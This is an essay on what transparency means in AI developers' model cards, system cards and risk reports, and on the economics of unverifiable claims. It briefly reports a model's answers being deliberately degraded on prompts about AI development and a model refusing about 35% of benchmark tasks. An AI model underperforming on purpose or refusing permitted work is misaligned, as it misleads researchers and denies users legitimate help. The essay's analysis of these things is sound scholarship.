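# What transparency means in AI disclosure when claims cannot be verified

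## The documents AI developers publish and the people who rely on them

Transparency in AI disclosure concerns what AI developers tell people outside the company about their models, and how far those people can rely on it. A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product such as a chatbot. When Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or another large developer releases one, it usually publishes documents describing what the model can do, how the company tested it and which dangers it found. Many of the results come from tests that only the company could run, so outsiders cannot repeat them to check the results. Whether such a document makes its developer transparent depends on what transparency means, who relies on the document and what access they have to the model. Transparency can be defined as concrete disclosure made in good faith towards the people who rely on it.

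### Model cards, technical reports, system cards and risk reports

The first of these documents was the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that a record of one to two pages accompany each released model. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, were responding to errors that had surfaced only after companies put their systems into use. Commercial face recognition software, for instance, had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT. The card has nine sections, which cover who built the model and for what purpose, the test data and results, ethical considerations and caveats, among other things. Its core is a set of performance figures for separate groups of people, by age or skin type for example, and for combinations of groups. The researchers acknowledged in their template that information on training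 data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and they did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques.

On Hugging Face, a website where people share models, engineers both write and read model cards. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) examined ten cards, five of which earlier studies had praised. All ten covered the data, the training process or the test results, but none explained how the developer would keep the model accurate over time. Google also uses the name "model card" for its short documents on the Gemini models. According to the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2026), these documents are meant to provide essential information on limitations, safeguards and safety performance, which the company may update later.

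A technical report is longer and grew out of the research paper, in which the people who trained a model explained how they did it. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) still likens technical reports to academic papers and lists their contents as capabilities, limitations and performance on benchmarks, which are standard tests with scored answers. The resemblance can be loose. OpenAI, for example, withheld GPT-4's size and the make-up of its training data from its 2023 report on the model. Technical reports may also arrive late. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the company publishes one detailed report per model family, and the next was to follow only after the 2.5 series became generally available, although people were already using the preview.

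System cards began at Meta. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) proposed an overview of all the components of an AI system and how they interact. A system here means the model plus whatever surrounds it in a product, such as filters and standing instructions. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) focused on ranking and recommendation products and named everyday users among the intended readers. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a business cannot judge the risk it is taking on from a description of the model alone, as in a model card, because much of the risk arises where data, model and product meet. OpenAI adopted system cards for its image generators, and its *DALL·E 3 System Card* credits both model cards and system cards as inspiration.

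The name "system card" now refers to a much bigger document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic published it with the model on September 1, 2026. It covers topics including weapons-related risks, hacking ability, harmful requests, the model's own welfare and scores on coding tests, and Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house. Many of the results in today's system cards describe the model without its surrounding system. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days after Anthropic's, reports testing the model on harmful requests with its system-level safeguards switched off, because the company wants the underlying behaviour to meet its standard too. By the end of the month, that card's change log had six entries.

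Risk reports are the newest of the four. In a pilot, Anthropic (2025) reviewed the risk from its models as of that summer, and Anthropic (2026) made the reports a regular requirement on February 24, 2026, when it rewrote its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. A risk report is an argument about all the company's models together, whereas a system card is mainly a record of tests on one model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from that February, for example, presents its case on sabotage by AI as numbered claims with the evidence under each.

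The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires each report to identify how models could cause catastrophe, give evidence on their capabilities and behaviour, describe the safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The company's own specialists write the draft, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, must approve. Anthropic publishes a new report every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models. It may redact the public version but commits to disclosing that it has done so. Other developers report differently. In November 2025, for example, Google DeepMind published a safety report on a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, and called its own estimates of possible harm highly uncertain.

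### Who reads them, and what for

Mitchell and colleagues had seven kinds of reader in mind, from software developers to people who "may experience effects from a model". Most downstream stakeholders, the people who deal with a model after its release, fall into five groups that have different decisions to make.

Application builders, who put someone else's model inside their own product, have to choose a model and then decide which safeguards to add. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model, which is some evidence that builders pay attention to documentation. But a download is weak evidence that someone chose a model carefully, and most of the largest developers' models are not available to download.

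A single sentence in a developer's documentation can settle whether a model is suitable for a researcher's experiments. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of a system card that it planned to subtly degrade Claude Fable 5's answers to prompts that seemed aimed at developing advanced language models. Anyone using Fable 5 to study language models could have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the immediate outcry among researchers and policy specialists. Anthropic revised the document two days after release, noting in the change log of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 that the earlier text had described an initial version of those safeguards.

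A regulator reading the same card must decide whether to demand more information or to step in. An ordinary user has a smaller decision, such as whether to trust the chatbot with a question about medication.

The fifth group consists of people who never chose the model. NTIA's *Information Flow* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by a US Commerce Department agency, gives the example of an employer that uses AI in hiring. The employer might need to know whether the people in the training data resemble its applicants. A rejected applicant has to decide whether to contest the result, and may not know that an AI system was involved. The applicant is unlikely to read a 200-page system card, which is a good reason to provide separate disclosures for separate audiences, as some commenters told NTIA they wanted.

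### One claim and three questions

System cards contain claims like "the model refused 98% of dangerous requests" (an invented example).

The first question is whether the number was disclosed, which a reader can settle by reading. In the thinnest sense it was, because the number is public. But a reader might also want to know how many requests there were, in which languages, who decided what counted as dangerous or as a refusal, and which version of the model answered. In its September card, Anthropic states that its nearest equivalent test covered 16 policy areas and seven languages, and it gives margins of error. It also explains that the score measures the share of responses that did not help with the requested harm, which isn't quite the same as the share of refusals.

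A reader can't verify the 98% without running the test again or looking at the records of the original run. A false figure can also be an honest mistake. On September 22, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. The original values had been in the published card for nearly three weeks.

A claim informs a reasonable reader if it gives them grounds to change their beliefs. Even a true score of 98% can fail to do this. If the test consisted of crude requests that every recent model refuses, the reader has learned almost nothing about this one. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so the figure means little without a second one for harmless requests refused by mistake, which Anthropic does report. A score of 98% would be more impressive on a harder test, such as OpenAI's test of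 challenging prompts, which it built around cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates on this test do not represent ordinary traffic.

The setting matters at least as much. Anthropic measured the harmless response rate of Claude Fable 5.1 in two configurations. The rate was 99.53% on claude.ai, the company's consumer site, where standing instructions precede every conversation. It was 94.67% without such instructions through the API, which other companies' software uses to access the model. The failure rate was therefore about eleven times as high through the API (5.33% against 0.47%). Neither figure includes the further safeguards that Anthropic applies in live use. An unqualified "98%" would be inaccurate for both configurations, and an application builder who relied on it could well skip the safety instructions that account for most of the difference.

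Any combination of the three answers is possible. For example, a company may have a true and alarming figure that it never publishes, or it may publish a false figure that changes many people's minds.

### What an outsider can get at

An outsider's access determines how much of this they can work out. A reader with only the document can check whether the 98% agrees with the other numbers in the card and with what the company published about earlier models. The comparison with earlier models is shaky, since both Anthropic and OpenAI caution that their tests change from one card to the next.

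An outsider who pays to use the model can run a real experiment by writing a few hundred dangerous requests, sending them in and counting the refusals. However, the result will be a different number from a different test, and it may reflect the product's filters more than the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how this affected independent testers' scores for Claude Fable 5. The product declined some questions and passed others to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the testers were no longer measuring quite the same thing, though none of them was wrong. One testing firm, Artificial Analysis, counted the older model's answers as part of the score. Another, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one of which treated every refusal as a failure. On a third test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks.

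Open weights allow more checking. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy on their own machines as often as they like, without the developer filtering the questions or replacing the model partway through. This makes the 98% figure much easier to test, but only for the model alone, because the weights do not include the filters on the company's own service.

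Training data and code would show, among other things, whether the dangerous requests in the test had already appeared in training. If they had, the 98% might reflect memory more than judgement. Developers can release a description instead of the data. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading how open a release is, includes a "data card" with summary statistics and an account of how the developer collected and prepared the data. The card is useful for spotting likely bias, but readers still have to trust a document.

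Only the company's internal records show whether the testers actually obtained 98%, and whether they also ran a version of the test that gave 91%. Few outsiders see such records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew on non-public documents for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&amp;D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the consulting firm Accenture will have evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to that of employees. One level of access doesn't always include another. A reviewer who has read the internal records may never have had access to the model's weights, and a hobbyist with the weights of an open model may know nothing about how its developer tested it.

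### Push and pull

In NTIA's terms, companies push disclosures out to stakeholders, and stakeholders pull information from AI systems through access to them, within the limits of intellectual property, privacy and security. All four kinds of document are push disclosures, so the company chooses the test, the wording and the date. Pull is the better way to find out something the company did not think to ask, or would have preferred not to ask, because outsiders choose the question.

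NTIA recommends a mixture of compulsory and voluntary measures. It also recommends keeping them up to date, since developers keep changing their systems after the first report. Developers also lack information. The maker of an image generator, for example, may not know how others have adapted it or what harm followed, and may make inaccurate claims about it as a result.

In practice, the company also influences most of the information that outsiders gather for themselves, because it sets the price, the terms of use and the filters. A builder might read in a system card that a model has a 98% refusal rate, then send a thousand of their own requests through the API and count 900 refusals. The claim may be false, or the builder's requests may have been harder. To find out, the builder would need the original requests and the rules for grading them, which the company can decline to share.

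## Defining transparency as concrete disclosure in good faith

Whether a company that keeps its test questions private counts as transparent depends on how you define transparency. Lambert (2023), in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, proposed that "transparency is openness in good faith". Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, was responding to the index, a scorecard on which a Stanford University research centre had just rated ten AI organisations. He thought that the index's definition of transparency suited technology companies, and that the index compared models anyone can download with models whose makers' claims no outsider could verify.

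Both "openness" and "good faith" are ambiguous. Openness could mean anything from publishing a web page to releasing the weights, and good faith could describe what a company wants or how it behaves. Replacing "openness" with "concrete disclosure" resolves the first ambiguity by requiring the company to say something specific enough that it could turn out to be false and could change a reader's decision. This standard is lower than many researchers would set, because a company can meet it without releasing a model.

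### Transparency as a means

Lambert published his definition alongside a long critique of the scorecard that he wrote with SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron. The four argue that transparency is worth having because it helps bring about other things, such as accountability. They object to adding up disclosures without asking which harm each one might reduce. In *The ethics of information transparency*, Turilli and Floridi (2009) took a similar view, calling transparency a "pro-ethical condition" that can enable or impair other ethical practices.

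For support, the critique cites the ethical charter of BigScience, the research collaboration that built the openly released language model BLOOM. The charter does treat transparency as valuable only as a means, but the goal it names is reproducibility, whereas Lambert and his co-authors name accountability. The two goals call for different disclosures. A researcher needs the data, code and model to reproduce a result, while a regulator trying to hold a company to account may get more from a dated record of who approved a release and what they knew. Yet what Lambert and his co-authors want released (data, model and evaluation procedures) mainly serves reproducibility. In the version on the blog of EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, they concede that weights and training data are not everything, especially for people who use commercial products.

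Transparency is a means to other ends, so something else can take its place. BigScience's charter describes all its values of this kind as substitutable. For example, a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool might rely on an inspector who has seen everything and publishes only a verdict. The hospital could be just as safe even though the developer has told it nothing. So a lack of transparency doesn't prove that anything is wrong with a product, and a disclosure that helps nobody has little value.

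### The firearms pamphlet

The four critics argue that a gun company does not become more transparent by handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries, though doing so may be good practice. Likewise, they argue, a developer does not become more transparent by writing fifty pages about the harm its model might do.

Requiring concrete disclosure works well against generic pamphlets. A gun company's leaflet explaining that bullets cause internal bleeding contains nothing about that company's guns, and a competitor could hand out the same one. Much writing about AI risk is just as generic. For example, a warning that language models could help people spread disinformation would be equally true of every model on the market.

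The comparison works less well if the pamphlet reports that one pistol in fifty fired when the company dropped it on concrete. The pamphlet is still about harm, but it now gives customers information that the company had and they did not. Today's system cards contain a good deal of this kind of information. For example, Anthropic reports separate results for Claude Fable 5.1 on its consumer site and through the API, which is much closer to reporting the drop test than to issuing a pamphlet without it.

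A company's speculation is a harder case. Suppose the gun maker publishes an internal memo predicting that small children will manage to release the safety catch. No child has done so yet, and the prediction may be wrong, but the memo shows what the company believed when it sold the gun, which a parent or a court might well want to know. Risk reports consist largely of such judgements. A forecast of harm discloses something if it reveals the company's evidence or reasoning about its own product, so the critics go too far in treating writing about hypothetical harm as separate from transparency. They are right, though, that a report's length doesn't show that it is transparent.

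### Rival definitions

Under the narrowest rival definition, a company is transparent to the extent that it has published certain specified information. A scorecard needs something like this because two assessors can agree on whether a figure has been published without having to agree on whether it is true or useful. But companies can learn to supply whatever is on the list, as the critics complained.

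*Factors Influencing Telemedicine Adoption Among Health Care Professionals*, an interview study, quotes the management scholars Schnackenberg and Tomlinson, who define transparency as "the perceived quality of intentionally shared information from a sender". Its three dimensions are disclosure, clarity and accuracy. Accuracy requires the information to be true, but the word "perceived" weakens that requirement. A company that invented its figures would count as highly transparent as long as everyone believed them.

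The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued for more than two decades that disclosure alone achieves little. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from her BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill (2002) pointed out that transparency destroys secrecy but may do nothing about deception, which she considers the real enemy of trust. It can add to deception, because people who know their words will become public may massage the truth or write something bland. *Transparency is Surveillance* (2021) extends this point to experts, who may invent reasons when they have to explain themselves to non-experts. An AI company might, for instance, attribute a late launch to safety testing when the real cause was a chip shortage.

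In *Regulating for Communication* (2012), a policy brief on the press, O'Neill sets her own standard: speech fails to communicate if its intended audience cannot get hold of it, understand it or assess it. Assessment is the most demanding of these requirements. Powerful speakers are neither infallible nor disinterested, O'Neill explains in *The rights of journalism and the needs of audiences* (2013), so audiences need to be able to judge both the evidence and the interests behind it. An AI company reporting on its own model fits this description because it can misconfigure a test and it profits from a good score.

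O'Neill also sat on the working group behind the Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012), a report on scientific data from Britain's national academy of science. The group held that merely disclosing data has very little value. It called for "intelligent openness", which makes four demands:

- Data must be accessible, so that people can readily find them.
- They must be intelligible to those who want to scrutinise them. Different audiences may need different versions. Britain's medicines regulator has clear rules for the data it needs from a clinical trial, but working out what to give a patients' support group is much harder.
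- They must be assessable. Recipients should be able to judge whether a claim is speculation or rests on evidence, how competent its source is, who paid for the work and what other interests might have influenced it.
- They must be usable, at a minimum by other scientists, which requires background information on how the researchers obtained and treated the data.

Collins (2012), a member of the group, estimated in *An intelligently open enterprise* that preparing data properly costs between 1 and 10% of research funding. Collins also warned that large-scale disclosure does not usually satisfy the criteria.

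The Royal Society's leading example is an outbreak of *E. coli* that began in Hamburg in May 2011, made about 4,000 people ill and killed more than 50. Scientists in China, working with colleagues in Hamburg, released a draft genome of the bacterium under an open licence. Others assembled the genome within 24 hours, and within a week researchers had filed two dozen reports on the strain. The first team's intentions hardly mattered, because anyone with the skills could rework the data. Readers of a system card can rarely do the same. The less they can rework, the more they depend on the writers' honesty, so good faith matters more for AI disclosure than it did for the genome.

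The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, demands less access and pays more attention to the people affected by AI. Under its *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, those who build or run AI should commit to "transparency and responsible disclosure" by providing meaningful information that suits the context. This information should help people understand what AI can and cannot do, know when they are dealing with it, and challenge results that harm them. The OECD does not define "responsible" there, but it states that transparency does not generally extend to proprietary code or datasets, which may be trade secrets or too technical to help anyone understand an outcome.

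This contradicts Lambert and his co-authors, who consider weights and training data central because without them readers must take the company's word for many claims. Much of the disagreement is about who the disclosure is for. A rejected job applicant could do more with one plain paragraph on why the software ranked her low than with the model's weights, but the weights would be more useful to a researcher who doubts a published refusal rate. *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* calls transparency relational for this reason. Even so, "meaningful" is a vague word, and under the OECD principle the company is the first to decide what it covers.

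Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, question the assumption behind most calls for transparency that people who can see into a system can understand and govern it. Google engineers, for example, had complete access to the photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas, but still could not say precisely where the fault lay. A snapshot of code and data also goes out of date as a system changes, and exposure may achieve nothing if nobody has the power to sanction the organisation. These objections apply to releasing weights as much as to publishing system cards. However, Ananny and Crawford also hold that people come to understand complex systems by interacting with them, which is a reason to prefer giving outsiders access over giving them more documentation. Their argument implies that, under any definition of transparency, an honest and specific disclosure can still leave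 readers unable to explain the model or do anything about it.

### Motive and conduct

Commercial law defines good faith more exactly. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that US states have adopted with variations, defines it as "honesty in fact and the observance of reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing". The first part concerns what the seller believed, and the second concerns what the seller did, which a court can compare with the way decent traders behave. The code's earlier general definition required only honesty, so a seller who had never looked under the bonnet could in good faith tell a buyer that the car ran well. California's law on frontier AI similarly combines belief and conduct, excusing a false statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

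Good faith in disclosure means disclosing honestly and with the aim of leaving the reader correctly informed, including about what is unfavourable. For a company, it makes more sense to ask whether it did what someone with that aim would have done than to ask what its motive was. A system card may have a hundred contributors, among them a researcher who wants readers to know the worst, a product manager who wants a smooth launch and a lawyer who wants to avoid lawsuits, so there may be no single motive to find. Readers can also be just as well informed when the motive is selfish. If executives publish all their bad results only to embarrass a competitor that hides its own, readers learn as much as they would if the executives had wanted to inform them.

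That requires a standard of conduct, and AI developers don't have an established one. They have published system cards for only a few years and have largely set the customs themselves, so even a practice that every company follows might be unfair to readers. Other fields have better benchmarks. O'Neill argues that media organisations should disclose the payments they receive and make, their interests, their errors and most of their sources. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* lists five rules from Blastland and colleagues for anyone who presents evidence: inform rather than persuade, offer balance without false balance, disclose uncertainties, state the quality of the evidence and pre-empt misinformation. An editor could check a system card against most of these rules. "Inform rather than persuade" is harder to check because it again depends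 on motive.

### Four disclosures compared

Suppose that a developer has put 500 dangerous requests to its model in English and the same 500 in Swahili. The model refused 490 of them in English (98%) and 410 in Swahili (82%). Four invented developers in this position behave differently:

- The candid developer publishes both figures, the number of requests and the rules for grading the answers.
- The selective developer publishes the English figure in the same detail and leaves out the Swahili one, knowing that readers will assume the 98% holds generally. Every sentence is true.
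- The well-meaning developer writes that the model "is generally safe but can make mistakes", because its staff sincerely think that numbers would confuse people.
- The evasive developer publishes the well-meaning developer's sentence, word for word, in order to hide the Swahili result.

| Definition of transparency | Candid | Selective | Well-meaning | Evasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified information is public | Yes | Yes, unless the list covers other languages | No, if the list requires figures | No, if the list requires figures |
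| Communication the audience can assess | Yes | Apparently, until the omission comes out | No | No |
| Intelligent openness | Partly, since nobody can rerun the test | Partly, until the omission comes out | No | No |
| Responsible disclosure | Yes | Doubtful | Arguable | Arguable |
| Openness in good faith | Good faith, limited openness | No | Good faith, hardly any openness | No |
| Concrete disclosure in good faith | Yes | No | No | No |

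The selective developer is the hardest case. It satisfies a checklist that requires only a refusal rate. It also appears to meet O'Neill's standard, because readers can assess the English figure, although she would surely call it deception once the omitted results came out. The OECD's wording is more useful here than it looks, because the developer has given Swahili speakers no meaningful information about the model's limitations. But the requirement of good faith directly addresses what the developer did wrong, which was to publish an accurate figure in order to mislead readers.

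The well-meaning and evasive developers published identical words, so anyone who judges by the text alone has to treat them alike. This seems right from the reader's side, because a builder deciding whether to launch an app in Kenya learns nothing useful from either disclosure. Lambert's definition separates the two developers, and the well-meaning one deserves less blame, but its sincerity doesn't help its readers. This is the main reason to require concreteness as well as good faith.

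Some researchers would not call even the candid developer transparent. It has kept its 1,000 requests private, so it fails the Royal Society's test of usability, and Lambert and his co-authors would also want the weights and the training data. That is reasonable if the goal is to reproduce the result. But the builder can act on the 82% today, and publishing a large set of dangerous requests has its own drawbacks.

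A plain refusal to disclose fits none of the four definitions. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* observes that OpenAI "states plainly its intention to be nontransparent" about how it built GPT-4. OpenAI was at least honest about this, so its readers knew what they were missing, whereas the selective developer's readers do not. But it was still not transparent about GPT-4's construction, because it disclosed only its intention to withhold that information.

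### Whether anyone can verify good faith

The main objection to including good faith in the definition is that readers can't tell a well-meaning developer from an evasive one. People want transparency because they don't know whether a company is honest. If they have to establish its honesty before they can call it transparent, the definition doesn't help them. Appointing someone to check may only raise the question of whether the checker is trustworthy. O'Neill asks this of auditors, examiners and the police, and concludes that there is no complete answer to the old question of who will guard the guardians.

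Part of the objection to including good faith in the definition confuses what a word means with how we can tell whether it applies. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, and we keep belief in that definition even though we cannot observe it directly. Juries cannot observe intent either, so they infer it from what people did. Without good faith in the definition, a developer that discloses selectively would count as transparent, which is surely worse than being unsure whether it is.

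The rest of the objection is practical. Conduct leaves observable signs, but they can be ambiguous, as in the critique by Lambert and his co-authors. They disclosed that they had worked on BLOOM-Z, a model whose score they were disputing, or belonged to institutions that had. In the later version on EleutherAI's blog, they admitted overlooking a point that the scorecard awards for full access to a model, and expressed regret. O'Neill asks for this kind of openness about interests and errors. But the later version also omits, without a note, a passage about disclosing data workers' pay and location, and still refers back to it. A friendly reader would attribute this to hasty editing and a hostile one to embarrassment, and the text is compatible with both.

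AI companies leave similar signs. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health test and logged the change, and Anthropic published both of its figures for Claude Fable 5.1, including the worse one. A single documented deception nearly proves that a company acted in bad faith, but candid admissions are weaker evidence of good faith, because a company can make many of them and still omit something major.

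Companies can also learn to produce signs of candour. Lambert and his co-authors cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and this applies to displays of candour too. A company might confess to trivial errors so that readers stop looking for serious ones. Publishing a seriously unfavourable result is harder to fake. Whatever the company's motive, doing so may cost it sales, and readers get the result.

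The reply is still useful because it replaces a question that no outsider can answer with several that someone could. No test will show whether the selective developer meant well, but a person with access to its records could check whether it ran the requests in any other language and how the model did. That person could catch the omission without judging what the executives felt.

Readers would then have to trust that person, so the regress continues. O'Neill accepts that some trust always remains, but thinks people place it reasonably when they can trace a claim to a particular source and run some checks on that source's reliability. By this standard, the objection holds for a new company that gives outsiders no access, since its readers can only assume good faith. It is much weaker against a company that has published for years, corrected its mistakes in public and let outsiders see its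 test records.

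## When a claim nobody can check still carries information

A reader who cannot check a claim can still ask whether the developer would have made it if it were false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that a new model is safe enough for some purpose, and the developer then announces that it is safe. If every developer would announce this whatever its tests had found, the reader should stay at 60%. But suppose developers of safe models always say "safe", while developers of unsafe ones say it only half the time. For every 100 models, readers would then hear 60 true claims and 20 false ones, so the reader's belief should rise to 60/80, or 75%. If only a tenth of the developers with unsafe models lied, it should rise to about 94%.

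The claim in this example was informative even though nobody could verify it, because some of the developers with unsafe models did not make it. So the value of a claim depends on what stops a company with bad results from making it.

Economists worked out much of the theory in the early 1980s. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of it into two branches. In one, the informed party can say anything without penalty. In the other, it can withhold information but cannot lie, because others can verify what it says. A typical system card contains both verifiable and unverifiable claims.

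### Cheap talk

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it costs nothing to send and nobody can verify it. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a well-informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, whose response then affects them both. They showed that when neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reports only a range within which the truth lies. The message can be more informative when the two sides want more similar things. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in part of the proof and corrected them, and the theorem stands.)

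Suppose a model's safety is a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and only the developer knows it. The reader wants to rely on the model as much as the score warrants, but the developer wants the reader to rely on it as if the score were 10 points higher. If readers took exact scores at face value, a developer with a 50 would announce 60. Readers would learn to subtract 10, the developer would start adding 20, and the exact figures would soon mean nothing.

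Two vague messages can still be credible. Suppose "low" means a score below 30 and "high" means a score above it. Readers who hear "low" will act on the midpoint of that range, 15, and those who hear "high" will act on 65. A developer with a score of exactly 30 would like them to act on 40, which is 25 points from both, so it doesn't care which message it sends. Developers below 30 prefer "low" and those above 30 prefer "high", so none of them gains by lying.

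If the developer wants readers to overestimate the score by only 2 points, the same reasoning allows five ranges, with boundaries at 4, 16, 36 and 64. If it wants them to overestimate by 25 points or more, no message carries any information. The ranges get wider towards the top. With five ranges, the lowest is 4 points wide and the highest is 36, so readers learn more when the developer reports a low score.

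An AI developer's unverifiable claim is more credible to readers who share the developer's interests. A developer and an application builder both lose if the builder's app fails in public, so the builder has some reason to believe a claim such as "this model is unreliable in Swahili" without testing it. A regulator deciding whether to delay the launch has much less in common with the developer, so the same page of a system card can be informative to the builder but nearly worthless to the regulator.

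### Making a lie expensive

A developer's claim can carry information if making a false one might lead to a penalty. Suppose a developer gains G if a false claim is believed, but gains nothing and pays a penalty F if it is caught, which happens with probability q. Lying is then profitable on average if (1 − q)G is greater than qF, which means q is below G/(G + F). With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 0.2. A company that cares only about money will therefore lie if it expects outsiders to catch one false claim in ten, but not if it expects them to catch three in ten.

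The threshold rises to G/F if the company keeps its gain even when someone catches it, as it may if customers have already signed contracts. With the same numbers, that is 0.25, so lying is profitable in more cases. Fines can't easily make up for low detection rates. If the chance of being caught is one in twenty, and a caught company does lose its gain, the penalty has to be more than 19 times the gain to deter lying. If the chance is zero, no penalty is large enough. This is why outside auditors, who can raise q, and statutes, which can raise F, work better together than separately.

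Small penalties for misreporting may have very little effect. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, extended Sobel and Crawford's theory with a second channel in which misreporting carries a penalty. As those penalties shrink, the outcome gets arbitrarily close to the one with pure cheap talk.

The gain from lying also depends on how much readers trust the claim. A company gains most from lying when nobody else lies, because readers then believe every "safe", and gains nothing when everyone lies, because readers then ignore the word. So it can be stable for some companies with unsafe models to lie while others don't, as in the opening example.

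Companies can also impose a penalty on themselves. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered products, such as cars, whose quality buyers cannot verify but whose failures they can see. A full warranty leaves the buyer equally well off whether or not the product fails, so the buyer no longer needs to know its quality. A rational buyer refuses anything less, concluding that the seller must gain by leaving some of the risk with the buyer. Grossman's other example is a lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss, so the client doesn't have to study the lawyer's record.

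An AI developer could similarly promise to pay customers for each failure of a specified kind. At $100 per failure, a developer whose model fails 1% of the time would pay an average of $1 per use, and one whose model fails 5% of the time would pay $5. But in the basic version of Grossman's theory, only the seller affects the chance of a breakdown, whereas an AI model's customers also affect it through what they ask and how they build their products. The promise is also worth little for the most serious harms, which could cost more than the company owns. Grossman was surprised that sellers did not use warranties more even for ordinary goods. For example, firms that sell burglar alarms don't usually insure their customers against theft, although customers can buy that insurance elsewhere.

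### Reputation and when to spend it

A company that expects to keep selling has another reason to tell the truth. The classic account is Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). According to Rasmusen's summary in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (1989), sellers expect future prices to exceed the cost of producing one more unit, so they keep quality high to protect those future profits. Honesty in disclosure can work the same way, because customers' trust is an asset that a company loses if they catch it lying.

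Suppose that trust earns a company an extra 2 a year, and that it values each year's profit at 90% of the previous year's. Its future profits from trust are then worth 18 today. A lie that brings in 10 now puts this 18 at risk, but the company keeps the 10 even if customers find out and leave. Lying therefore pays whenever the chance of discovery is below 10/18, or about 56%, compared with 20% in the example with a fine.

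A company gains by lying when the future profits from its reputation are worth less to it than what the lie would bring now. If the company in the example has only an even chance of surviving each year, its future profits from trust are worth about 1.6, and it will lie to gain 10 even if discovery is certain. An unusually large prize has the same effect, so a developer might be truthful about dozens of routine releases and then exaggerate just before a share sale, or when it thinks that one launch will decide who leads the market. It loses even less by exaggerating if its customers cannot easily switch to a competitor.

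Reputation can stand in for verification only if people eventually find out whether a claim was true. For claims about ordinary performance they usually do, because a builder whose app keeps failing will notice without access to the developer's records. A claim such as "our safeguards would stop a determined attacker" is harder to judge, because years without an attack are consistent with both strong safeguards and weak ones that nobody tested. If an attack does succeed, the harm may be so great that the company's loss of credibility no longer matters much.

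Readers can use a company's record on checkable claims as evidence about the rest. Someone who has rerun ten of a developer's published tests and got similar results has some grounds for believing the eleventh, which only the developer can run. That inference holds if the same people and habits produced all the figures, or if the company would lose a lot by damaging its record. It fails if the company is careful with the checkable figures because others can check them. A company could even report small claims accurately so that readers will believe a big false one.

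### Reading silence as bad news

When readers can check claims, they can also learn from what a company leaves out. Grossman gives the example of a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may state it or say something vaguer, but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. A seller who says "at least six" must have exactly six, since one with seven would have said "at least seven". Because buyers reason this way, the seller does best to state the exact number.

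Economists call this "unravelling". The sellers with the best products disclose their quality first, because they don't want buyers to assume it is average. That lowers the average quality among the sellers who stay silent, so the next-best have a reason to disclose too, and so on down to the worst. Grossman showed that even a monopolist that will never meet its customers again discloses everything.

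Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data about a product, but cannot misreport any. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response to that is full disclosure. Milgrom pointed out that this relies on a strong assumption, in effect that buyers can verify both each fact and the statement "I have reported everything I know". Readers of a system card can rarely verify both. They may be able to check a published benchmark score, but not whether the company ran four other benchmarks and didn't report them.

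Milgrom also examined a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman can then report the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one reported. Suppose a company runs ten tests and publishes the best three. If the scores fall at random between 0 and 100, the best three will average about 82 and all ten about 50. A reader who knows there were ten tests can correct for this, but a reader who thinks there were only three will overestimate the average by about 32 points.

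### How silence becomes ambiguous

Unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly, a case the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia analysed in 1983. According to Zhu's lecture slides on that work, the cost may come from publishing information that competitors can use. For example, an AI company might have to describe its training methods to explain a good safety result.

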